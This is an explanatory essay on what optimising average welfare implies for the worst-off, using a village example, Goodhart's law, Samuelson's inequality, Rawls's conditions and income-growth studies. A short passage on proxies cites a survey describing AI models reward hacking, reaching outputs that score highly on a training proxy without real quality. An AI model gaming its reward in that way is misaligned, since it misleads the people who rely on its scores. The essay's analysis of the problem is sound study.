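# Average and minimum welfare when a proxy for welfare is optimised

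## The average, the worst-off person and what it means to optimise a proxy

The average welfare of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare divided by the number of people. Its minimum welfare is the welfare of the worst-off person. The two usually rise and fall together, since a good harvest or a new vaccine tends to help people at the bottom along with everyone else, so for many purposes a government can track either one. The choice between them matters when someone tries to make one as high as possible. Welfare economists and moral philosophers have long argued over how much weight the worst-off deserve. Researchers on AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, now face the same problem, because these systems may strongly optimise whatever quantity their designers choose.

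Suppose a village has five people with welfare levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5 and the minimum is 2. The village council can either build a port or open a clinic. The port would change the five people's levels, in the same order, to 1, 5, 7, 9 and 13. Four of them would gain and the average would rise to 7, but the worst-off person's welfare would fall by half, to 1. The clinic would change the levels to 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, raising the average to 5.4 and the minimum to 4.

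Suppose the council has noticed over many years that average and minimum welfare move together, so it decides to raise one of them as far as possible. Will the other still rise too? The question arises whether the council cares about the minimum and uses the average as a proxy, or the reverse.

### Scoring a whole population

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life is going for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists identify welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists with getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists with goods such as friendship or knowledge that benefit a person whether or not she wants them. The choice of theory can change who counts as worst off. For example, a cheerful man who doesn't know that all his plans have failed is doing well according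 to hedonism but badly according to desire theory. Welfare can also be negative, as in a life of unrelieved agony.

Any of these theories will do for what follows, provided that welfare can be compared between people. To find the worst-off person, we only need to compare levels of welfare. Using the average also requires a unit of welfare to be the same size for everyone, because otherwise it makes no sense for the port's gains of 1, 2, 3 and 5 to outweigh one villager's loss of 1.

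A social welfare function turns everyone's welfare levels, u₁ to uₙ, into one score for the whole outcome. Two examples are the average, (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, and the minimum, min(u₁, …, uₙ). Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, write both as weighted sums. The average gives each person a weight of 1/n, while the minimum gives the worst-off person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. If the clinic raised the first villager's welfare above the second's, the weight of 1 would pass to the second, who would then be worst off. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that anyone who optimises an unweighted average has already taken a position on how to distribute benefits.

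*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives the standard objection to the sum, which is that it rates a world with half the people at 1 and half at 0 as highly as a world with everyone at 0.5. With a fixed number of people, the sum and the average give the same ranking. The minimum has the opposite problem, because a single person at 0 keeps it at 0 whatever happens to everyone else.

The maximin rule picks the outcome whose worst-off person is best off, but it leaves many ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives the example of three distributions, (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6), which maximin ranks as equal because the lowest figure in each is 1. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off positions, then the third-worst if those are also equal, and so on. It ranks the three in increasing order. The philosopher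 John Rawls, whom readers often associate with maximin, stated his "difference principle" in terms of what he called primary goods, the things any rational person would want, rather than welfare.

Between the sum and the minimum lies a continuum of functions with one adjustable number, α, for inequality aversion:

W(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W(u) = Σ log uᵢ, for α = 1

At α = 0 the formula is the plain sum. At α = 1 it is the sum of logarithms, and maximising that is the same as maximising the product of everyone's welfare, a criterion that goes back to John Nash's work on bargaining. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches the ranking by minimum welfare. The formula needs welfare levels above zero, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that discipline, credits the family to Mo and Walrand (2000).

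α sets the rate at which a gain to one person makes up for a loss to another. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, show that a small gain to a person with welfare uᵢ makes up for a loss (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α times as large to a better-off person with welfare uⱼ. In the village as it stands, the best-off person has four times the welfare of the worst-off, so a small gain to the worst-off makes up for an equal loss to the best-off at α = 0, a loss four times as large at α = 1, and a loss sixteen times as large at α = 2.

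Economists often convert these scores into an "equally-distributed equivalent", the level of welfare that, if everybody had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. This puts the scores for every value of α on the same scale. The equivalent is a power mean, and *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses it in that form to compare voting rules. The values for the village are as follows.

| Outcome | Welfare levels | α = 0 (average) | α = 1 | α = 2 | α → ∞ (minimum) |
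|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5.00 | 4.54 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Port | 1, 5, 7, 9, 13 | 7.00 | 5.28 | 3.27 | 1 |
| Clinic | 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.21 | 4 |

The port is easily the best option on average welfare. At α = 1 the clinic is very slightly better, and by α = 2 the port is worse than doing nothing. So two councils could both call themselves averse to inequality and still disagree about whether the port improves on the present, and no fact about the village would settle their disagreement. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, treats the corresponding parameter in the measurement of income inequality as a value judgement and considers it a merit of the method that the judgement is explicit. Chen and Hooker object that α has no meaning apart from its role in the formula, which gives a practitioner little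 basis for choosing 2 over 1. People still use it, including in new areas. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) applies a family of this kind to generative AI tools that must decide whether to query the user before answering.

### The options and the proxy

A social welfare function ranks outcomes but doesn't determine which ones are available. The feasible set contains all the combinations of individual welfare levels that resources and technology allow. Its Pareto frontier consists of the feasible outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody losing. If the village has only the three options in the table, all three lie on the frontier, because the clinic lowers the best-off villager's welfare by 1 and the port lowers the worst-off villager's by 1. The clinic beats "no change" on both average and minimum, yet "no change" is still on the frontier, so being on it is a weak recommendation.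 Maximising the average always leads to an outcome on the frontier, since any gain that made nobody worse off would raise the average further. Maximising the minimum may not, because maximin, unlike leximin, allows a council to stop at (1, 3, 5) when (1, 3, 6) is feasible.

Optimising a quantity means searching the feasible set for the outcome where that quantity is highest. The true objective is what the optimiser or the people it serves ultimately want more of, and the proxy is what the optimiser maximises instead. People use proxies because the true objective is often too hard to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives the examples of step counts for health, test scores for education and GDP for welfare. He also distinguishes several ways a proxy can fall short. It may include only some of the things that matter, as it would if it counted only four of the five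 people in the village. It may include all of them but combine them too simply, for example in an unweighted sum because the right weights are unknown. Or it may measure something else that is correlated with the goal.

The correlation comes from experience under a limited set of conditions, the ordinary range. Suppose that until now only the harvest has changed welfare in the village, and that a good year added 1 to everybody's welfare and a bad year took 1 away. In those records the average and the minimum are perfectly correlated. But the records include no ports, so the council can't conclude from them that a port that raises the average will also raise the minimum. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation in some reference set of cases does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. It also notes, fairly, that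 not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation pressure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in AI training, where the proxy is a score built from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks. Early on, high scores go with real quality, but later the model reaches kinds of output for which the score is no longer a guide.

### Goodhart's law

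The usual name for this trouble is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data is apt to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin, which Marilyn Strathern made popular in 1997. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

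- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. The villages with the highest scores in a happiness survey include some that happened to answer on a good day, so their real welfare is likely to be lower than their scores.
- *Extremal*: very high values of the proxy occur only in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Income and welfare may rise together among households with ordinary working hours, which is poor evidence about an economy that maximises income by having everyone work ninety hours a week.
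- *Causal*: the optimiser changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Contented citizens file few complaints, but a ministry that closes its complaints office makes nobody more contented.
- *Adversarial*: other people, with goals of their own, respond to the proxy. If a government pays districts to raise the welfare of their poorest registered household, a district can strike that household off the register.

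*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, argues that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about and that the adversarial kind is too broad to be of much use. The regressional kind is still instructive for the average and the minimum. If the average is a proxy for the minimum, the error is the gap between them, which is 3 in the village today, 6 with the port and 1.4 with the clinic. Selecting for a high average therefore tends to select for a wide gap as well, that is, for inequality. If the error is independent random noise, a higher proxy still predicts a higher goal, but the expected gain in the goal is smaller than the gain in the proxy. The extremal kind is more serious because the relationship between the proxy and the goal can itself change. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this change can be sharp, which makes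 it harder to predict.

The failure also varies in severity. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimising the proxy is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. The port in the table is a strong case, but it would be a weak one if it left the first villager at 2.

### Two different gaps

A welfare figure can mislead in two ways that are easy to confuse. Measured welfare may differ from real welfare (the measurement gap), and average welfare may differ from minimum welfare even when every measurement is perfect (the distribution gap).

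Suppose the council learns about welfare from a telephone survey, and the first villager has no telephone. On the survey's figures, the port raises the average from 5.75 to 8.5 and the minimum from 4 to 5, while the real minimum falls from 2 to 1. Changing the rule does not help. The surveyed villagers would be at 5, 7, 9 and 13 with the port and at 5, 5, 6 and 7 with the clinic, so the two options tie on the minimum and leximin breaks the tie in favour of the port. A council that sincerely puts the worst-off first would still build the port, because it has no data on the first villager.

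If the first villager had a telephone and the survey were flawless, a council that maximises the average would still build the port, knowing exactly what would happen to her. Better data cannot close a distribution gap, because the council has made no mistake about the facts and would need a different objective.

Real proxies often have both gaps. GDP omits much of what makes a life go well, and it counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on economic justice, a rise in national income indicates a rise in social welfare only under stringent assumptions, most notably that the distribution of income is already the best one.

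Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make a similar distinction for AI systems. Direct alignment means a system pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment means it pursues goals consistent with those of everyone it affects. In their example, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement, and it increases political polarisation. This is a failure of direct alignment if it dismays the developer, and of social alignment if he finds out and carries on. The parallel is loose, because a distribution gap can remain even when the operator is society as a whole. Somebody still has to decide how to combine different people's interests, which is why *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats the alignment of any algorithm that affects more than one person as a problem of social choice.

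Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong's 2021 post, *The reverse Goodhart problem*, describes the distribution gap in terms of proxies. In his example, someone whose true objective is total or average welfare optimises a proxy, doing the best for the worst-off. Armstrong uses the title phrase for cases in which optimising a proxy hard raises the true objective faster than the proxy itself. In a reply, Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, asked whether there is any good reason to expect total or average welfare to stay correlated with the welfare of the worst-off far outside the ordinary range.

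## What the average and the minimum imply about each other

Only a few links between average and minimum welfare follow from arithmetic alone. These hold for any population under any policy, however strongly it optimises a proxy, but most are very weak in a large population.

Let A be the average, m the minimum and n the number of people. Everyone has at least m, so the total is at least n × m, and dividing by n gives

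A ≥ m

The average and the minimum are equal only when everyone has the same welfare. Because the average is never below the minimum, it must grow without limit if the minimum does. Byrnes used this fact in his reply to *The reverse Goodhart problem*. With a smaller rise in the minimum, the average can still fall. If all five villagers moved to 3, the minimum would rise from 2 to 3 while the average fell from 5 to 3. The average is certain to have risen only once the minimum passes the old average of 5.

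The converse is false, because the average can grow without limit while the minimum stays at 0. If one villager has 0 and the other four each have x, the average is 4x/5, which rises with x. With n people the average is (n−1)x/n, so in a country of millions the person at 0 makes almost no difference to it.

### When welfare has an upper limit

That example needs the other villagers' welfare to rise for ever. If nobody's welfare can exceed some limit M, the others can compensate only so far for one person's misery. Everyone's welfare adds up to nA. The n−1 people other than the worst-off have at most (n−1)M between them, and the worst-off person has whatever remains:

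m ≥ nA − (n−1)M

Rearranging gives M − m ≤ n(M − A). The right-hand side is the population's total shortfall from the limit, and at worst one person bears all of it.

On a scale from 0 to 100 with a population of 1,000, an average of 99.95 means a total shortfall of 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, so nobody can be below 50. If the average is 99.9, the total shortfall is 100, so one person could be at 0 and the other 999 at 100. An average of 99.9 therefore guarantees nothing about the minimum. With 8 billion people, the average must be within about 0.0000000125 of 100 to guarantee anything, a margin too small to measure. M must also be a limit on welfare itself. A survey scale that stops at 10 has a limit by design, but that doesn't show that no life could go better than the lives of people who answer 10.

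A high average limits how many people can be badly off. If the maximum possible welfare is M and the average is A, people fall short of the maximum by M − A on average. Each person at or below some level L falls short by at least M − L, so the share of the population at or below L is at most (M − A)/(M − L). This limit is the same for any population size. If the maximum is 100, an average of 99.9 means that at most one person in a thousand is at 0, which in a world of 8 billion could be 8 million people.

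### Adding the standard deviation

The council could track inequality as well as the average. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, s, the square root of the average squared distance from the average. The villagers' distances from their average of 5 are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. Their squares average 4, so s is 2.

The economist Samuelson (1968), in *How Deviant Can You Be?*, proved that no member of a population can lie more than √(n−1) standard deviations from the average. For the worst-off person this means

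m ≥ A − s√(n−1)

To see why, let d be the worst-off person's distance below the average. Distances from the average sum to zero, so the other n−1 people must be above it by d in total. For a given d, the standard deviation is smallest when these people all have the same welfare, because replacing two unequal welfare levels with their average reduces the spread without changing the overall average. Each person is then d/(n−1) above the average, and the squared distances add up to d² + d²/(n−1), or d² × n/(n−1). The sum of squares is ns², so ns² ≥ d² × n/(n−1), which gives d ≤ s√(n−1).

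This inequality holds even if welfare has no upper limit, and for five people it is quite informative. In the village as it stands, it guarantees a minimum of at least 5 − 2 × 2 = 1, and the true minimum is 2. The clinic would cut the standard deviation to about 1.02 and raise the guaranteed minimum to about 3.4. The port would raise the average to 7 but double the standard deviation to 4, so the guaranteed minimum would fall to −1. A council that saw only the average and the standard deviation would have some reason to worry about the port.

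The guarantee weakens as the population grows. Samuelson begins by remarking that a man can't be a million standard deviations above the mean when fewer than 4 billion men exist. He puts the limit at about 60,000 standard deviations for a population of 3.6 billion, and for 8 billion it is about 89,443. The standard deviation is a kind of average, so one person in a large population has little effect on it. If 8 billion people were all at 70 except for one person at 0, the average would be about 69.99999999 and the standard deviation less than 0.001, and both would look excellent.

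Knowing that the distribution is symmetric tightens the bound only a little, from √(n−1) to √(n/2) standard deviations, or about 63,000 for 8 billion people. Asking about a group rather than one person helps much more. Samuelson shows that r people, where r is even, can't all be more than √(n/r) standard deviations from the average. The worst-off 1 per cent therefore can't all be more than 10 standard deviations below it, however large the population.

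### A bell-shaped population

Real populations are rarely as lopsided as the ones in these proofs. If welfare is normally distributed in a population of 8 billion, only one person is expected to be more than roughly 6.3 standard deviations below the average. With an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, the worst-off person should be at about 7, while Samuelson's inequality would permit a level near −894,000.

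| Population | Average needed, on a 0 to 100 scale, before it guarantees a minimum above 0 | Furthest the minimum can be below the average (Samuelson) | Typical distance with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | above 99.9 | 31.6 standard deviations | 3.1 standard deviations |
| 1 million | above 99.9999 | 1,000 standard deviations | 4.8 standard deviations |
| 8 billion | above 99.9999999875 | 89,443 standard deviations | 6.3 standard deviations |

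The bell-curve figures are much more comforting, but they rest on strong assumptions. Each person's welfare must be an independent draw from a single bell curve, and the curve must keep its shape out to the one-in-8-billion level. Bell curves tend to arise where many small, independent influences add up, but extreme misery often has one large cause, such as a famine or a prison camp, that affects many people at once.

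If one person in a million, or 8,000 people in all, were at 0 for a reason of this kind and everyone else followed the curve, the average would fall by less than 0.0001 and the standard deviation would rise from 10 to about 10.0002. A random survey of 100,000 people would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing all 8,000. So the bell curve could fit all the available data very well and still be badly wrong about the minimum.

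Even where the curve is right, the minimum can fall while the average rises. If a policy raises the average from 70 to 75 and the standard deviation from 10 to 11, the expected welfare of the worst-off person falls from 7 to 5.7, because each extra point of standard deviation lowers it by 6.3 points.

### Units and levels

So far we have treated welfare levels as numbers that can be added and ranked. Whether real welfare can be added and ranked in this way depends on which comparisons between people make sense. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, liken each person's welfare to a contour map with the uphill directions marked. If comparisons between people are impossible, the maps are separate sheets. If levels can be compared, the sheets are joined, and we can tell whether a point on one person's map is higher than a point on another's.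 Comparing gains and losses requires knowing how steep the slopes are.

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, make precise why the minimum needs comparable levels of welfare and the average comparable units. They specify which changes to the welfare figures leave the real information unchanged. A rule for ranking outcomes should give the same ranking before and after any such change. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes such conditions as ruling out the use of certain kinds of information in judgements about welfare.

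If units are comparable but levels are not, there is no fact about who is worst off, because each person's zero point is arbitrary and we may add a different constant to each person's figures. Adding 10 to the first villager's figures raises the average by 2 under every option, so the ranking by average doesn't change. But she is now at 12 without the port and 11 with it, which makes the second villager the worst-off, at 4 without the port and 5 with it. The port used to lower the minimum and now raises it, although nothing about the village has changed.

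If only levels are comparable, we may apply the same increasing function to everyone's figures, stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. This never changes which outcome has the higher minimum. An increasing function preserves the order of the figures, so the worst-off person in each outcome remains the worst-off, and the higher minimum remains higher.

Applying the same increasing function to everyone's welfare can reverse the ranking of two outcomes by average. Suppose that two people would be at 0 and 9 in one outcome, and both at 4 in another. The unequal outcome has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. If we take the square root of every figure, the unequal outcome becomes 0 and 3 and the equal one becomes 2 and 2, so the equal outcome now has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. It has the higher minimum on both scales. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons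 of well-being*, state more generally that no such function changes the rankings by maximin and leximin, but some change the ranking by total welfare.

The comparisons available can determine which rule to use. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) surveys theorems that start from a few modest conditions, such as that a rule must favour whatever everybody prefers and must ignore people's names. If only units are comparable, ranking by the total is the only rule that meets the conditions. Maximin is the only one if only levels are comparable and the rule may not favour the better-off over the worse-off.

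Someone who doubts that units of welfare are comparable need not adopt the minimum. D'Aspremont and Gevers consider the argument that leximin is preferable because it needs less information. They are unpersuaded, because they think that once we allow any comparisons between people, the information leximin needs is not really easier to get. Comparisons can also be rough. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, complained that the literature had attended only to the extremes of full comparability and none, and he developed the cases in between. The port lowers the first villager's welfare by 1 and raises that of the other four by 11 in total, so it raises total welfare as long as a unit of her welfare is worth less than eleven of theirs. A council could be confident of that without knowing the exact exchange rate.

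Having both kinds of comparison still leaves a limited choice of rules. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem for populations of three or more. Once we add the condition that people unaffected by a decision should have no influence on it, the only rules left are leximin and rules that rank outcomes by total welfare whenever the totals differ.

Rules with an intermediate inequality aversion also require a meaningful zero point. The clinic's narrow win over the port at α = 1 depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to every villager's figures changes no comparison of levels or of gains, but it makes the port win, with an equally-distributed equivalent of 16.5 against the clinic's 15.4. A council that wants a compromise between the average and the minimum must therefore know more about welfare than a council that adopts either one.

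### When the shape of the scale is unknown

Much of the evidence on welfare comes from surveys that ask people to rate their lives, often from 0 to 10. Nobody knows for certain whether the step from 2 to 3 represents as large a change in welfare as the step from 7 to 8. Even if it doesn't, the answers still rank levels of welfare correctly as long as everyone uses the scale in the same way. They therefore show which outcome has the higher minimum, but they may not show which has the higher average. People who use the scale differently create a separate problem of measurement error.

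In the village example, ranking the options by α = 1 is the same as ranking them by the average of the logarithms of everyone's figures. So a council that prefers the clinic at α = 1 might be averse to inequality, or it might care only about average welfare and believe that true welfare is the logarithm of the recorded figures. It would make the same choices among these options either way.

None of the village's rankings by average holds under every possible stretching of the scale. For a ranking to hold, the higher-ranked option would have to be at least as good as the other at every position, from the worst-off to the best-off. The clinic is at least as good as "no change" at the bottom four positions, but it lowers the top one from 8 to 7, so "no change" would have the higher average if the step from 7 to 8 were large enough. The ranking by minimum is clinic, then "no change", then port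 on all of these scales.

The first inequality, A ≥ m, holds on any scale, but a minimum that grows without limit on one scale can stay bounded when that scale is stretched. For example, the function 100u/(u + 1) turns an unlimited scale that starts at 0 into one that never reaches 100. Any argument in which the minimum goes to infinity therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of the scale.

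Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy" can reveal which of two groups is happier on average only under conditions that are unlikely ever to hold, and they reject those conditions in nine prominent areas of happiness research. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, are more optimistic. Their experiments suggest that most people use the scales roughly evenly. They also reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates, and calculated how much the scale would have to be stretched to reverse the sign of each effect. About 60 per cent of results can be reversed if any increasing function is allowed, but only about 25 per cent if the stretching is limited to what the experiments make plausible. Stretching the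 scale cannot reverse a comparison of medians.

That is fairly reassuring for anyone who wants to know whether something raises or lowers average welfare. It is less helpful to a council deciding whether some people's gains outweigh another's loss, because that depends on their relative sizes. Kaiser and Lepinteur find that relative sizes are much more sensitive to how the scale is stretched. Even plausible stretching substantially changes their estimates of how much income would make up for being unemployed.

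## Why the average and the minimum usually rise together

The average and the minimum are only loosely linked mathematically, so their usual correlation must come from the way societies work. Shared goods are part of the explanation. A clean water supply or a vaccination campaign protects whoever lives nearby, and excluding the poorest would often cost more than including them. Richer countries can afford more of these goods. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, observes that governments invest more in education, health care and infrastructure as their countries grow.

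Gains also spread through wages. A growing economy usually needs more workers, and where employers compete for unskilled workers, their wages rise. Trade can also raise these wages in a poor country with many unskilled workers. But Margitic and Ravallion (2018), in *Lifting the Floor?*, point out that growth may shift demand away from less educated workers, in which case the lowest standard of living could fall as the average rises.

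Taxes and transfers pass on to the poorest some of the gains that don't reach them through wages. Margitic and Ravallion used household surveys from 122 developing countries to estimate the "floor", the lowest lasting standard of living that anyone has. Pensions, cash transfers and similar programmes raised it by $0.48 a day on average. These programmes cost $0.88 per person per day, so the poorest got less than an equal share of the money. Most of the gain came from public pensions. Social assistance, which governments often target at the poor, raised the floor by only 1.5 cents a day.

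Finally, people who are comfortable today may support a safety net because they could need it themselves. In Margitic and Ravallion's model, the median voter chooses the level of social spending, out of either altruism or fear of becoming one of the poorest. If growth raises the median voter's income, spending tends to rise and the poorest benefit. If the gains go only to a rich minority, spending can fall, which may lower the minimum even though growth did the poorest no direct harm.

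### Rawls's two conditions

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) named two conditions that describe how gains spread through a society. He introduced them to explain his difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. John Harsanyi and others disputed that principle, but the conditions are useful even if one rejects it.

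Rawls imagines three representative people, one each for the most favoured, middle and least advantaged groups. He compares their "expectations", meaning the primary goods each can look forward to. Starting from equality, he raises the expectations of the most favoured group and traces what happens to the other two.

- *Chain connection*: if an advantage to the top raises the expectations of the lowest position, it also raises those of every position in between. For example, if better prospects for entrepreneurs benefit unskilled workers, they benefit semi-skilled workers too.
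- *Close-knitness*: nobody's expectations can change without everybody else's changing. On a graph, none of the curves has a flat stretch.

Chain connection says nothing about cases in which the lowest position doesn't gain.

Later accounts of these conditions disagree. Mandle (2014), in *Chain connection*, an entry in a reference work on Rawls, says that close-knit positions must all change but need not gain or lose together. *Close-knitness* (2015), an entry in the same work, says they rise and fall together. Rawls's diagrams support Mandle. In one, chain connection fails beyond a certain point, so the bottom is still rising there but the middle is not. Rawls says all his curves are close-knit, so the middle can't be flat there and must be falling.

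Some summaries also make chain connection too strong by requiring that anything that helps the bottom helps everyone. A tax on the rich to pay for aid to the poor would violate that version but not Rawls's, which applies only when the gain to the bottom comes from a gain to the top.

Even if both conditions hold, the average and the minimum may not rise together. Suppose a society has three groups of equal size, whose welfare changes as follows when the top group advances.

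| Top | Middle | Bottom (minimum) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.44 | 4.65 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 4.94 | 5.81 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 6.33 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

This society is chain-connected because the middle gains whenever the bottom does, and close-knit because no group's welfare ever stays constant. Everybody gains until the top reaches 8, a range Rawls calls the region of positive contributions. Beyond it, the minimum falls while the average keeps rising. Rawls acknowledges that this can happen and says it depends on the sizes of the groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* gives the example of a growing supply of labour that pushes down the lowest wages. The workers don't benefit from this, though owners and middle-class consumers may.

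In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that under these assumptions the difference principle has the same practical consequences as maximising average utility. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, showed that this is wrong, because the two principles can lead to different points on chain-connected curves. In the revised edition, Rawls claimed only that the consequences are "somewhat similar".

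Shenoy and Martin also defend chain connection against the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought it clearly false. Arrow gave the example of a government that cuts both income tax for high earners and welfare payments. They reply that chain connection doesn't apply, since the worst-off lose. This is correct, but it means the condition offers no protection in the cases that would worry someone who cares about the minimum.

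Rawls declines to examine how likely the two conditions are to hold, but he thinks chain connection is plausible in a just society, where institutions serve interests that everyone shares and positions are open to all. His lowest position represents a whole class, such as unskilled workers. The worst-off person may be doing much worse than that class's representative, and his curves would not show this.

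### Losing on the way to a higher minimum

The worst-off may also have to lose before they gain. Hun Chung demonstrated this in a 2022 paper and explains the result in *Would Helping the Poor Benefit Everybody?*, from The Journal of Politics. His model has the same three groups, starts from equality and makes the expectations of the middle and the bottom depend on those of the top. It satisfies both of Rawls's conditions, but the curve for the bottom has two peaks with a dip between them, and the second peak is higher.

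The difference principle prescribes the second peak. A society that gets there by steadily raising the expectations of the top must pass through the dip, where the worst-off lose. Chain connection allows this because it applies only when the worst-off are gaining, and close-knitness allows it because it excludes only flat stretches. For example, new machines might first put unskilled workers out of a job and only later make the economy productive enough to pay them more than before.

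Chung also considers two peaks of equal height. Like maximin, the difference principle permits a society to stop at the first, even though the middle and top groups would be better off at the second. A lexical version of the principle, which works like leximin, requires the second peak, but the dip remains. According to Waseda University's *Would Helping Only the Least Advantaged Benefit Society as a Whole?* (2022), Chung objects that this version can also lead to very different verdicts on almost identical cases.

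How much of this contradicts Rawls is debatable. In *A Theory of Justice* he says that everyone gains from movement within the region of positive contributions, and a society in the dip has left that region. The second result is harder to reconcile with his view, since he says that once the principle is fully satisfied, nobody can gain without a loss to the least advantaged.

Chung's result shows that such dips can occur, but not how common they are. It also assumes that a society has to travel along the curve and can't jump from one peak to the other. Still, a cautious council faces a dilemma if there is a dip. If it accepts only changes that help the worst-off, it will stop at the first peak and never reach the second.

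### Growth and the incomes of the poor

The best-known evidence that the average and the minimum usually rise together concerns income. Dollar and Kraay (2002), in *Growth Is Good for the Poor*, studied 92 countries over four decades and found that the average income of the poorest fifth rises in proportion to overall average income. Dollar, Kleineberg and Kraay (2013), in *Growth Still Is Good for the Poor*, repeated the work with better surveys. They measured growth within 117 countries over 299 periods between surveys at least five years apart, and regressed growth in the incomes of the poor on growth in average income.

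The coefficient was 1.06 for the poorest fifth and 1.00 for the poorest two fifths, and neither differs significantly from 1. So when average income grew one percentage point faster, the incomes of the poor tended to grow about one point faster too. Growth in average income accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in income growth for the poorest fifth and 77 per cent for the poorest two fifths. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.81 and 0.88. The published version, by Dollar, Kleineberg and Kraay (2015), extends the sample to 121 countries and has the same main finding.

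The income of the poor equals average income multiplied by a term for the share that goes to them. It follows that

coefficient = 1 + Cov(growth in the poor's share, growth in average income) / Var(growth in average income)

A coefficient of 1 means that the poor's share of income does not systematically rise or fall when growth is faster. Dollar and colleagues call their findings, in a sense, "non-results", because they confirm only that growth leaves the distribution of income unchanged on average.

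Some regions differ from that average. In East Asia and the Pacific the coefficient was well below 1, so faster growth tended to come with a smaller share for the poor. In Latin America in the 2000s it was above 1. Yet the incomes of the poorest two fifths rose by 3.7 per cent a year in Asia in that decade and by 2.3 per cent in Latin America, because average income was growing much faster in Asia. *The growth elasticity of poverty* (2024), a World Bank paper covering 575 periods of growth between 1981 and 2021, finds that growth reduced poverty significantly less in Sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere, even after allowing for differences in initial poverty, income and inequality.

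The data also reveal little about which policies would keep the two figures together. Dollar and colleagues tried 17 variables, from inflation to primary school enrolment, in every possible combination. After accounting for average growth, they found at best very modest evidence that any of the variables was associated with faster or slower growth for the poor. CEPR, a think tank that criticised Dollar and Kraay's earlier work, called the correlation "not controversial" but rejected their conclusion that policies such as openness to trade benefit the poor.

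### From the poorest fifth to the poorest person

The average income of the poorest fifth can rise even when the poorest person's income falls. Suppose the poorest fifth of a town is 20 people, 19 with an income of 10 and one with an income of 5. If the 19 incomes rise to 12 and the last falls to 1, the group's average rises by about 17 per cent while the minimum falls by 80 per cent.

*Are the world's poorest being left behind?* (Ravallion, 2016) comes closest to measuring the minimum itself. Ravallion estimates the floor as a weighted average of consumption among people who consume less than $1.25 a day. Each person's weight is the probability that they are the poorest, which is higher for those who consume less and falls to zero at $1.25. He doesn't use the lowest figure in a survey because that person may have been ill for a week or have answered wrongly.

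By this method, the floor in the developing world rose by 9 cents in 30 years, from $0.59 a day in 1981 to $0.68 in 2011. Average consumption rose from $2.70 to $5.23 over the same period, so the floor as a share of the average fell from 22 per cent to 13 per cent.

That conclusion depends on who might count as the poorest. If the candidates are always the poorest fifth of the population, however much they consume, the floor almost doubles over the same 30 years, growing about as fast as the average. Ravallion thinks this assumption is less plausible, since more people could be living at the floor in a poor society than in a rich one. He has a point, but it is uncomfortable that whether the poorest were left behind can depend on this choice.

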